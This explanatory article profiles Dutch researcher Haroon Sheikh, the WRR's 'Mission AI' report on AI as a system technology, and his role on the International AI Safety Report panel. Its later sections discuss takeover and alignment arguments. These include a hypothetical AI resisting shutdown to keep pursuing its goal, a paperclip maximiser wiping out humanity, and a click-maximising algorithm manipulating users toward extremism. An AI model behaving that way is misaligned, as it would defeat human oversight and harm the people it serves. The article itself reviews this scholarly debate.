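# Haroon Sheikh on AI risk and governance

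## Who is Haroon Sheikh, and what does the Dutch nominee to the AI safety panel do?

Haroon Sheikh is a Dutch philosopher and political scientist who studies how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), affect relations between states. He is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR in Dutch), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. He also holds a chair at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and writes a newspaper column. Since 2024 he has sat as the Dutch nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and on how to manage those risks.

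Much of Sheikh's work on AI is co-authored or published under an institution's name. To understand what Sheikh thinks about AI risk, readers therefore first need to know how these institutions work and who in them is responsible for the wording.

### Career

Sheikh has a Pakistani father and a Surinamese mother and grew up in the Netherlands. He told de Jong (2023), in the interview *The West will have to run to keep up*, that he spent some summers in Pakistan, where the family spoke Urdu and went to the mosque. In other summers, Surinamese relatives came to stay for months, and in between he attended Christian schools. He said people close to him held completely different ideas about the world, which was one reason he turned to philosophy. He still calls himself a philosopher first, "a thinker with a penchant for multidisciplinary work".

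According to the WRR, Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy in Leiden and Oxford, then took a doctorate in philosophy on how ancient traditions influence modern societies. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk was one of his supervisors. Sheikh also worked in finance for more than ten years, according to *Haroon Sheikh*, a November 2025 speaker biography from the Digital Society Conference. He was a principal researcher on emerging markets at the investment firms Cyrte and Dasym, and he wrote a book on a related subject, *The Rise of the East*, about Eurasia and the new world order. From 2015 to 2018 he ran Freedomlab, a think tank that advises on new technology and shifts in global power.

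Sheikh began his column in the daily newspaper NRC in May 2016 and his job at the WRR in October 2018, according to his VU Amsterdam staff profile, *prof. dr. Haroon Sheikh*, which gives no end date for either. Alongside his WRR work, he holds an endowed professorship in Strategic Governance of Global Technologies at the university. He also takes part in EuroStack, a project on European digital sovereignty.

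### How the WRR works

The WRR dates from 1972 and has had its own law since 1976. According to its *Task and position*, the council studies questions that cut across policy areas and have long-term consequences, which day-to-day policymaking tends to neglect. It also aims to question assumptions that policymakers take for granted.

The council proper has eight members, all professors, in fields that range from economics and law to health and water management, according to the WRR's *Organization*. The King appoints them for five years and can reappoint them once, but the cabinet makes the political decision beforehand. In October 2026, for example, ministers agreed to the prime minister's proposal to make Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance in Rotterdam, the next chair. He will succeed Corien Prins, who is leaving after ten years, on 1 February 2027, according to Rijksoverheid's announcement,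 *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026).

Sheikh belongs to the research staff and did not go through such an appointment. The staff has a core of around 15 people, with about ten more on a flexible basis. The WRR lists him as a research fellow under *Office*, its staff list, and not among its *council members*. English-language biographies call him a "senior research fellow", "senior researcher" or "senior scientist", but these are all names for the same staff post.

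Council members and staff are easy to confuse because they work on the same texts. The WRR calls itself a "writing council". Its members do research, help with the writing, and chair the project teams in which the research staff work. Staff and council meet every two weeks to go through chapters and drafts. Outside experts review the text for scientific quality, and then the council adopts it. In a statement on its integrity, the WRR (2017) said that its reports belong to the council as a collective, and that this joint responsibility strengthens its independence. A research fellow may draft a chapter and argue for a particular sentence, but the council decides whether to keep it.

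The cabinet picks the WRR's members, which raises the question of how independent the council can be. The WRR points out that the members do not answer to the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's own department, and that the council sets its own work programme, though it must consult the prime minister first. An outside committee evaluates the council every five years and publishes its findings. The staff are civil servants and must follow the state's code of conduct. Those who also work for a university, as Sheikh does, must follow the academic code too.

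The WRR has no power over policy. "We provide a framework for thinking. Political choices remain political choices," Sheikh said in an interview for the Dutch accreditation council RvA, *Quality infrastructure in a fragmenting world order*. The government responds formally to the recommendations and adopts some of them. Sometimes an idea gains support only years later, when circumstances have changed.

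*Mission AI*, the WRR's 2021 report on AI as a "system technology" comparable to electricity, came out of this process, and Sheikh was one of several co-writers. In the 2023 interview with de Jong, he recalled that the WRR had advised the Netherlands to master AI in certain sectors, such as agriculture and healthcare, instead of trying to do a bit of everything. He said the government had not taken up this advice, and remarked of the follow-up in general, "It's all progressing way too slowly." That criticism is Sheikh's own, and others on the project may not share it.

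### Where the International AI Safety Report came from

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared body of evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver the resulting report, with a secretariat inside the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

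The project was first called the "State of the Science Report". It got a new title and a panel of advisers on 1 February 2024, when the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* presented 32 panel members. The government said it had drawn the guiding principles from good practice in bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

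Each country from the Bletchley summit nominated a member of the panel, as did the United Nations, the European Union and, later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio did not choose the members. Governments made quite different choices. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full report, lists an official of the Department of Commerce for the United States, a Sony executive for Japan and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China. The Netherlands nominated Sheikh, a researcher from a body that advises the government but takes no instructions from it.

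### What a panel member can do

The panel's rules appeared on the same day as the panel. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the panel meets at least twice while a report is being developed. Bengio chairs the meetings, and the members give feedback on drafts. The secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat then try to build consensus among the members, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix.

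So Bengio has the final say over the scope, the composition of the writing group and the content, including the wording of the final version. Panel members have the right to comment and to put dissent on record, but they have no veto. The interim report does have a section headed "Differing views".

These rules covered only the interim report and the first full one, and the government meant to review them before any later edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second report. More than 30 people write the text, under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers consider all comments and use them "where appropriate", so the Dutch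 nominee is one of many reviewers, and the writers are not required to follow his advice.

Bengio and his co-writers have also come to describe the panel's role more narrowly. In his foreword to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later comments on the full draft. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October 2025 update published between the two full reports, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorsed no particular policy. Bengio and colleagues repeated this in a further update that November and in the second report. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the members' work changed. The writers may only have wanted to prevent a misunderstanding.

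The British government has stated that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the first full report. Governments nominated the panel and one of them hosted the secretariat, so this can only be a claim about control of the text. The written rules support that narrower claim.

### The editions, and Sheikh's place in them

There have been three main publications so far, and Sheikh appears in all of them. The interim report came out in May 2024, the week before a second summit, held in Seoul, and had 75 contributing experts. Bengio lists "Prof. Haroon Sheikh" of the WRR as the panel member for the Netherlands. The first full report followed in January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris, with 96 experts. Bengio again names Sheikh for the Netherlands.

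The second report, published in February 2026, lists the countries and organisations represented on the panel but refers readers to a website for the members' names. The Netherlands is listed, but the United States, which had a nominee for the earlier editions, is not. The publication record for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes Sheikh among 92 credited authors. That credit does not by itself show that Sheikh helped write the report, because the record combines writers, senior advisers and panel members in a single list. According to the report, the panel gave feedback and a separate group did the writing.

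### Whose opinions are they?

Membership of the panel is weak evidence of what a member believes. It shows that the Netherlands considered Sheikh suitable to judge such a text, and that he had the chance to comment on drafts. In both the interim report and the first full report, Bengio states that the text does not represent the views of the chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments behind it. The second report uses the slightly softer wording "does not necessarily represent", but the reader still cannot attribute a finding to any one member. The first full report also states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

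Members could register dissent but did not have to, so a member's silence is only weak evidence that he agreed. He might have let a point pass because it seemed minor, because it lay outside his field, or because Bengio had already partly addressed his objection. For instance, the second report discusses how people might lose control of AI systems, but Sheikh's name in its author list is no evidence that he finds the danger large or small.

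Besides the drafting, panel members are also to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a July 2025 notice that lists Sheikh as the Dutch member. If Sheikh presents one of the report's findings to a Dutch audience, he is doing what the panel asks of its members. The finding remains the report's unless he adds a judgement of his own.

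Similar caution applies to his seat on a Council of Europe committee on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) and freedom of expression. The Council of Europe's membership list, *Committee of Experts on the Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes seven representatives of member states and six independent experts whom the Council of Europe appointed. Sheikh is one of the seven, representing the Netherlands.

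Sheikh speaks for himself in the NRC column, in interviews and lectures, and in the books he wrote alone, such as *Embedding Technopolis* and *Atlas of the Digital World*. Even in interviews, he often uses "we" to mean the WRR, as when he listed for de Jong what "we" had recommended on AI.

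## What does it mean to call AI a system technology?

The WRR uses the term "system technology" for technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine. They depend on many other technologies to work, people find uses for them almost everywhere, and over decades they change how a society lives. *Mission AI* argues that AI is also a system technology, and that governments can prepare for it by studying how societies dealt with earlier ones.

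### The origin of *Mission AI*

The Dutch cabinet asked the WRR for advice on "AI and public values", where public values are the things a government is supposed to protect, such as privacy, safety and equal treatment. According to the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government wanted an overarching, multidisciplinary study to supplement the many already done on AI's impact. It also wanted to know whether its existing policy instruments were good enough.

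Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, in *Mission AI*, report that they interviewed more than 170 outside experts, including inspectors, civil servants, privacy campaigners, Microsoft staff and AI researchers such as Max Welling and Pedro Domingos. The council sent the Dutch original, *Opgave ai* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021. It lists six writers, with Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers as project coordinators, while the cover of the 2023 English edition lists three. Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers adapted the English edition for foreign readers but did not update it, so it describes AI as it stood a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

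### Three marks and a new name

In 1992 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general purpose technology" for technologies with very broad uses. Such a technology has three defining features. It spreads into many sectors, production processes and products. It keeps improving, becoming cheaper and more efficient. It also leads to complementary innovation, in which people invent things that build on it, and productivity rises across the economy.

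Sheikh and colleagues check AI against each mark. For the first, they cite uses in farming, manufacturing, finance, medicine and government. For the second, they point to the growth of computing power and a run of research milestones. For the third, complementary innovation, they admit that AI was too young for anyone to show it conclusively, and they rely on forecasts by Accenture, PwC, McKinsey and Deloitte of large productivity gains. These firms sell advice on adopting new technology, so this part of the case rested on predictions from interested parties.

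The WRR concludes that AI qualifies as what economists call a general purpose technology, but it chose not to use that term. Economists who study general purpose technologies mostly try to measure their effects on growth, while the WRR wanted to describe changes that are hard to put in numbers. Economists also argue at length over which technologies belong on the list, a question the WRR did not need to settle. By one count the literature contains twenty-eight, and some authors go back as far as the forging of bronze.

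Unlike "general purpose", the word "system" also conveys that the technology has many parts and acts on the systems of a society. Electricity needs generators, cables and batteries, and AI needs data and hardware. Society's systems have to adapt to the technology through trial and negotiation.

Electricity is the earlier system technology that most resembles AI. Both reach people through other products or services, as electricity does through lamps and radios. Researchers also worked on both out of curiosity long before anyone saw the lucrative uses, whereas the builders of the combustion engine had uses in mind from the start.

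### Why the authors did not list AI's effects

The cabinet had asked how AI affects public values, and a list would have been the obvious answer. Many already existed, and one inventory counts more than 300 ethical codes and guidelines for AI. Sheikh and colleagues consider such lists useful for surveying current problems, but dangerous if officials assume they are complete.

They start from how widely people will use AI. Wherever people use it, AI can affect what matters there, such as good care in a hospital or a fair hearing in a court, as well as the values that usually appear in AI guidelines, including transparency and explainability. Since AI may be used anywhere, it may affect any public value. Its spread has barely begun, so any list of the values it affects is provisional.

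Another difficulty is that earlier system technologies had effects that nobody foresaw. Electrical appliances, for example, changed the position of women. Some technologies also changed the values by which people judged them. The car made long journeys and new kinds of youth culture possible, and so influenced ideas of freedom and privacy. For the same reason, the authors distrust the word "impact". It suggests that technology acts on a finished society from outside, when the two shape each other, sometimes for the better.

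This is a convincing argument against trying to list every effect of AI. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide what to inspect first, and the premise that AI may affect every value doesn't help it choose. Sheikh and his co-authors instead list five tasks that, in their reading of history, every society faces with a system technology.

### The example of the car

In the early twentieth century, horses covered city streets with manure, which stank and spread disease. Many people therefore welcomed the car as cleaner transport. It did get rid of the manure, but they did not foresee that it would pollute cities in its own way. They thought of the car as a carriage without a horse, an error that the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "horseless carriage syndrome".

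Sheikh and colleagues note that the car also needed steel, tyres, dealers, spare parts and above all roads, which federal laws of 1916 and 1921 helped to provide in the United States. Motorists competed with market traders, riders and pedestrians for the street and gradually pushed them out. In the 1930s the car lobby persuaded the public that roads were mainly for motor vehicles. Children learned to look out for cars, and crossing a junction diagonally became an offence. Meanwhile, three companies in Detroit came to dominate the industry.

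Rules for cars came slowly, usually after the problem they addressed. The Netherlands got its first urban speed limit in 1957, motorway limits in 1974, compulsory seatbelts for drivers and front-seat passengers in 1975, regular roadworthiness tests in 1982 and compulsory seatbelts for other passengers in 1992. Sheikh and his co-authors argue that such rules helped the car, because people were more willing to use something they trusted. Not every rule helped. Nineteenth-century British law, for example, required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle, which removed much of the point of having one.

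Sheikh and his co-authors compare the AI of 2021 to the car before seatbelts, number plates and driving tests. By the time most of these were introduced, the car had changed where people lived and how they spent their free time, and it had given the police far more power over citizens' private lives.

### Demystification: what are we talking about?

Each task comes with a question and two recommendations to the government. Four of the tasks concern Dutch society, and the fifth, positioning, concerns relations with other countries.

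Sheikh and colleagues observe that people don't tell myths about toasters, because everyone can see what a toaster does. It is less clear what a technology with countless uses does, so people project hopes and fears onto it, which interested parties encourage. Thomas Edison, for instance, campaigned for the use of his rival's alternating current in the electric chair so that people would associate it with death. Myths about AI range from the belief that algorithms are neutral to the idea that machines could turn against humanity.

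COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, illustrates the belief in neutrality. Its maker promoted such tools as more objective than human judgement alone. Researchers then found that COMPAS overestimated the risk for black people and underestimated it for white people. The program used a 137-point questionnaire about things like debt, poor education and criminal acquaintances, which the authors regard as indicators of poverty. Better data alone would not solve the problem, because some mathematical definitions of fairness conflict and somebody has to choose between them.

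Sheikh and his co-authors first recommend that the government make learning about AI an explicit goal, with small projects, short evaluation cycles and room for mistakes. Their second recommendation is to build "AI literacy" among the public, beginning with registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. Amsterdam already had such a register, with entries on parking enforcement, illegal subletting and crowd monitoring. Sheikh and his co-authors think a register has real value only if it starts a conversation with the people the algorithms affect. They also ask officials to watch their own language. The Dutch government had at first given the name "Black Box" to SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a court later prohibited.

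### Contextualization: how will it work?

An algorithm that outperforms doctors in a laboratory may still fail in a clinic. It needs good data, networks and chips, and an organisation that has changed how it works. Factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity, and the economy as a whole took years to become more productive. Sometimes people must also adapt the technology's surroundings, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "enveloping". A car, for example, performs far better on a paved road than in open country. Self-driving vehicles might similarly need special signs or their own zones.

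The people who work with AI matter as much as the equipment. The Crime Anticipation System, which the Dutch police use to decide where to patrol, once sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft. The system associated theft with places where people gather, such as parks, but cars are not allowed there. An officer with common sense would reject that advice. But people who are used to a reliable system tend to stop questioning it, especially under pressure, which is known as automation bias. Sheikh and colleagues therefore doubt that making a human formally responsible is enough. The driver of an autonomous vehicle, for instance, cannot react fast enough to prevent an accident.

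They recommend training and certification for people who work with AI or are responsible for its use, possibly including an "AI licence". They also want the Netherlands to choose a national "AI identity", a limited set of fields such as agriculture, logistics or healthcare. The government would then prepare the technical environment in those fields and use its purchasing power to support them.

### Engagement: who should be involved?

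Large companies and governments usually adopt a new technology first, so it initially strengthens those who already have power. Others respond with anything from violence to practical cooperation. Sheikh and colleagues argue that the Luddites, English workers who destroyed factory machinery in the 1810s, were defending workers' rights and did not object to technology as such. The Luddites slowed mechanisation in the textile industry and helped lay the foundations of the trade unions, although their name became a word for futile resistance to progress.

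A Dutch case shows what can happen when those affected by AI have no say. The tax administration used algorithms to look for fraudulent childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused thousands of parents. The scandal brought down the third Rutte government. The authors treat it as a failure of feedback, because too few people checked the system's output against what was happening to families.

Their remedy is to require feedback in all government uses of AI, both from the officials who work with a system and from the citizens it affects. This can be difficult. A recruitment algorithm, for example, never receives data on how well the people it wrongly rejected would have done the job. The authors also want the government to help trade unions, patient groups and tenants' associations understand AI, through funding, training and early consultation. These organisations know the people they represent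 but often know little about the technology.

### Regulation: what rules do we need?

Lawmakers who act early do not yet know what a technology will do. If they wait until they know, companies and habits have formed around it and are hard to change. Sheikh and colleagues see this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in the history of the internet, whose designers valued openness and left security problems that would now be extremely hard to fix. They advise lawmakers to accept some uncertainty and start anyway.

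They want a broad legislative agenda for what they call the digital living environment, by analogy with land-use planning. They cite as a model a 1998 Dutch government policy paper on the "information superhighway" that combined a general vision of the internet with concrete proposals for new laws and a plan to carry them out. In the short term, they ask for rules on matters such as automated decisions and liability.

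The other recommendation on regulation concerns power. In slides for the Dutch parliament's committee on digital affairs, titled *Opgave AI* like the report, the WRR asked for legislation on three developments: surveillance and data collection, the uneven relationship between public and private parties, and concentration of power.

Facial recognition is the clearest example of the first. Fear of total surveillance had already led San Francisco, Boston and Portland to restrict or ban it. On the second, the authors worry that public bodies will depend on companies whose systems they cannot inspect. They want contracts that guarantee the government access to data and algorithms. The WRR adds in the slides that public purchasers should use tenders more actively to protect public values.

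Concentration of power has the longest history. Standard Oil became a giant in oil, as did General Electric and Westinghouse in electricity, and powerful companies of the period argued that the market would correct any problems. The US Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, and Theodore Roosevelt later used it against Standard Oil. This shows that governments can act against dominant companies but tend to do so late, which is why Sheikh and his co-authors do not want lawmakers to wait for the same stage with AI.

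### The coordination centre and the ministerial committee

Prins and colleagues point out that experts or officials from one or a few ministries cannot manage a technology that is used everywhere. The WRR's final recommendation was therefore to create an AI coordination centre. Its *Opgave AI* slides list five functions for the centre: connect government organisations, collect expertise and monitor developments, help ministries make policy, bring new issues to politicians' attention, and serve as the official contact point under the European AI Act, which was then still a draft. The WRR suggested that the centre could also publish an annual "State of AI in the Netherlands".

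The WRR proposed a ministerial committee, a subcommittee of the cabinet, to give the centre political backing, because a centre staffed by officials can gather knowledge but cannot settle a conflict between two ministers. The council's chair and secretary called this backing essential in their letter to Rutte.

### What the government did

The same letter asked for the cabinet's response, as the law on the WRR provides. Some of the council's recommendations were already under way. Parliament had called for a national algorithm register in January 2021, ten months before the report, and by September the government had listed one as an ambition in its digital strategy. The WRR can therefore claim only part of the credit for such registers. According to Sheikh, its advice to concentrate on certain sectors had still not been followed in 2023.

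On 6 November 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a 28-page vision on AI. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the vision's aims as integrating AI into Dutch society, controlling reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security. The plan comes with 120 million euros for AI infrastructure, safety and support for smaller businesses, according to *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (IO+, 2026).

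The opening lines of the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) resemble the WRR's argument. Ministers write that the change is already well under way and that AI is more than just another technology. But many people were saying this by 2026, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the WRR's influence.

The ZZD-coalitie, a Dutch group that campaigns for "careful and caring" digitalisation, has criticised the cabinet on engagement. It complains that a narrow set of interests shaped the cabinet's vision and that ministers ignored public concern about very large data centres. A year earlier, the group and more than 700 citizens and experts had called for public AI infrastructure and citizens' councils. The group is judging a plan that did not give it what it asked for, but early consultation should prevent this kind of complaint.

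### How far does the comparison hold?

Sheikh and colleagues look for general patterns in history but warn against projecting the past forward in a straight line. They note that citizens and campaigners today have more influence than factory workers had during the Industrial Revolution, that markets are more global, and that scientists are better organised.

Sheikh and his co-authors cite several prominent supporters of the comparison. The AI researcher Andrew Ng equated AI's impact with that of electricity a century ago. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has compared AI with electricity and even with fire, but his company sells AI, and Sheikh and his co-authors name marketing as a source of inflated expectations. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had less of a commercial interest. In a 2018 work on the strategic implications of AI, he and his colleagues argued that AI is not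 an isolated technology and is similar to electricity and the combustion engine.

The critics the WRR cites object more to the economists' category of "general purpose technology" than to its use for AI. Alexander Field, an economic historian, published a critical analysis of the term in 2008. Alessandro Nuvolari, who studies innovation, argues that the literature focuses too narrowly on single inventions, when revolutions come from whole blocks of connected innovations, such as semiconductors, computers, software and network equipment together. The WRR partly meets this objection by stressing systems. But if Nuvolari is right, AI may be a late addition to the computer block, and the car of the early 1900s would then be a poor guide to AI's present stage.

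A more serious difficulty with the comparison is that engines and generators replaced muscle power, while AI does intellectual work. Sheikh and his co-authors address this with another of Floridi's ideas, that one technology can direct another without a person in between. In an ordinary car, the brake acts on a wheel when the driver presses the pedal, while in a self-driving car the control system determines when to brake. They accept that this raises questions about human control, responsibility and liability, but they still describe AI largely in terms of what people will do with it. Their own warning about the term "horseless carriage" applies here, because "the new electricity" is also a familiar name for something unfamiliar.

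The difference matters a great deal for timing. Sheikh and his co-authors expect the integration of AI to take decades, as it did with earlier system technologies. Those took so long partly because people had to redesign factories, invent appliances and work out new methods. If AI can do some of this intellectual work itself, it could shorten its own introduction, though we cannot infer from the history of electricity by how much. Parliaments, courts and the public would still need time to decide what to allow and whom to trust.

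History is therefore a better guide to how companies, governments and citizens behave around a new technology than to how fast AI will spread. It is no guide to whether a machine might pursue goals its owners did not intend, because steam engines and power stations had no goals.

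## What has Sheikh said about AI equalling or turning against people?

Sheikh has said little in his own name about whether AI could equal people or turn against them. The fullest discussion that carries his name is in *Mission AI* (2021), which he co-wrote. *Mission AI* lists both ideas among the myths about AI, but he and his co-authors take the goal of building human-level AI seriously and accept that a capable machine could do great harm without any ill will.

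### The first myth: AI will soon equal humans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across the full range of intellectual tasks. People have speculated about it since the field began. The mathematician I. J. Good described a future "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent ones. The writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the moment when machines would start to relate to us as we relate to animals. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected AGI in 2029 and the singularity around 2045. By 2021 several companies, including DeepMind, had declared AGI their goal.

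Sheikh and his co-authors argue that publicity makes AI that equals people look closer than it is. One of their examples is Sophia, a humanlike robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen at an investment conference in 2017. People then debated whether Sophia could marry or vote, and whether switching it off would violate its rights.

Competitions are more serious evidence, but the authors think people read too much into them. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where nearly 95% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia pages. The win showed that Watson could search that material, which is much less than mastering human language. Watson also performed poorly in medicine. In 2017 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas ended its work with Watson because some of its recommendations were "unsafe and incorrect".

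DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, impressed the authors more. But they point out that it drew on the knowledge of many human experts and had few uses outside such games. In a footnote they concede that a later program, AlphaZero, taught itself to play, which weakens the point about human help.

Their other main example is the self-driving car, which experts had been promising "within a few years" since 2012. The company Otto gave an impressive demonstration in 2016 under carefully managed conditions. Autonomous vehicles were then involved in several fatal accidents on ordinary roads. People can easily rotate an object in their minds, but this is hard for algorithms, so a car may fail to recognise a traffic cone that has fallen over.

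Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two American researchers who are sceptical of the field's promises, call the distance between expectation and reality the "AI gap". They give three causes:

- **Credulity:** People attribute human qualities to machines. A person needs intelligence to do certain tasks, but a machine may do them without it.
- **Imaginary progress:** People mistake success on a simple problem, such as a quiz, for progress on a hard one, such as understanding language.
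- **Lack of robustness:** A system that works in easy conditions may fail in harder ones. Driving on a motorway, for example, is far easier than driving through a city centre.

Marcus and Davis also compare AI research to climbing taller and taller trees, which will never get the climber to the moon. Sheikh and his co-authors similarly conclude that AGI was "far beyond the reach of current methods" and would need further fundamental breakthroughs. They write that all AI at the time was "narrow", meaning built for specific tasks. They expected more systems that outperform people at a single task, but no AGI for the time being.

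The examples support the conclusion that winning a contest does not prove general ability, but they do not show that existing methods would stop short of AGI. The comparison with trees relies on that second claim, which the optimists dispute.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The authors also criticise people who dismiss AGI altogether. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who compared AI with electricity, said that worrying about superhuman AI was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied that nobody is colonising Mars yet, but companies are already investing heavily in AGI. He compared AI researchers who see no need to worry to people who build a train that will go over a cliff and insist it will run out of fuel first.

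Sheikh and his co-authors side with Russell. They note that AGI is the field's goal and say society must take that goal "very seriously indeed". They reject the claim that machines will soon equal people, but leave open whether they ever will. However, none of their recommendations to the Dutch government is specifically about preparing for AGI.

### The second myth: malign AI could turn against humans

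Sheikh and his co-authors suggest that society's greatest fear about AI may be that it will equal people or turn against them, and they trace this fear to stories much older than computers. In the myths of Prometheus and Daedalus, and later in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, those who create artificial life cross a boundary and suffer for it. The word "robot" comes from a play about mechanical workers who rebel. Such stories give machines a lust for power, jealousy or a fear of death, but the authors see little reason to expect these in AI.

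They draw on two well-known sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he writes, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, but the goal has to come from elsewhere. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, similarly said that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence.

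Sheikh and his co-authors add that a malign AI would first have to reach AGI, of which they saw "no prospect". They also say that fear of malign AI distracts people from threats that already exist. Their example is the long debate over whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. At the time, simpler driver-assistance systems were already on sale and had been involved in injuries and deaths.

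### The danger the authors accept

Sheikh and his co-authors warn that AI could harm people without any ill will, as a missile does. A machine may be very good at achieving the goals that people give it, but those goals may be badly chosen. Researchers use the term "value alignment" for the task of preventing this by designing AI to pursue goals that match what people want.

Russell calls it the King Midas problem. In the legend, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He became rich, but his food and relatives turned to gold too, because his wish had left out everything else he cared about.

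The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the same idea to an extreme. He imagines a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may wipe out humanity first, without any hatred, so that no one can resist when it turns all the matter it finds into paperclips.

Russell also gives an example from ordinary life. A social media company wants more clicks on its content, because clicks bring in advertising revenue, and it gives an algorithm that goal. The algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what interests them, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm steers users towards extreme content. Sheikh and his co-authors present this as something that has happened, but they cite only Russell and give no measurements of users' opinions. The example explains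 clearly how a simple goal can go wrong, but it is weaker as evidence of what social media did to politics.

The paperclip example also exposes a weakness in the authors' use of Pinker. He is right that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to rule, but almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both help it succeed. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot do so once switched off, so it has a reason to resist even if it does not fear death. The authors dismiss the fear of death as a human trait, but they do not discuss how a machine with a flawed goal could behave as if it had that fear.

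### How far do they agree with researchers who fear catastrophe?

There is hardly any disagreement about malice. The authors take their main examples from Bostrom and Russell, who are among the best-known researchers warning of catastrophe, and neither expects machines to become evil. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose scenarios of this kind the authors also cite, lists "AI turning evil" as a myth in his book *Life 3.0*. He thinks the real worry is a competent AI whose goals differ from ours.

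Russell and Bostrom consider a catastrophe likely enough to justify a large research effort now. But Sheikh and his co-authors give no probability, call AGI "a very distant prospect" and want governments to deal first with harms that people already suffer. They discuss malign AI as part of demystification because frightening images have turned people against useful inventions before.

The argument about distraction depends largely on timing. A government can reasonably leave AGI to researchers and focus on faulty welfare algorithms if AGI is many decades away, but if it may arrive within a few years, the government also needs to prepare for it now. The two kinds of work overlap, since the social media algorithm and the paperclip machine fail for the same reason.

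### The first argument in 2026

The authors were right to distrust staged contests, so a fair test of their argument should use ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

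This makes the claim that all AI is narrow out of date, because one system now does many kinds of paid work. The warning about robustness still partly holds, since even the best-scoring system falls short of a professional's standard on more than half of the projects. The index also covers only remote computer work, so even a perfect score would not prove that AI equals people at everything.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will equal people. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month,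 Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Sheikh and his co-authors never said how many years they meant by "soon" or "distant", so nobody can check their prediction exactly. But even Erdil's more cautious forecast of 2040 is only nineteen years after their report. Kurzweil's date of 2029, which they cite as an example of such speculation, now falls between the two forecasts. Their judgement that this was "a very distant prospect" was defensible in 2021 but is a poor basis for policy in 2026.

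It is harder to say whether the authors were wrong that fundamental breakthroughs are needed. Today's models still rely on deep learning, the main method in 2021, but developers have added new ways of training them to reason and act. Some people would call these breakthroughs, others improvements to the same method. Either way, AI has come much closer to human abilities than the authors expected.

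### The second argument in 2026

The claim that machines can be dangerous without malice has held up well, unlike the claim that this danger will arise only with AGI.

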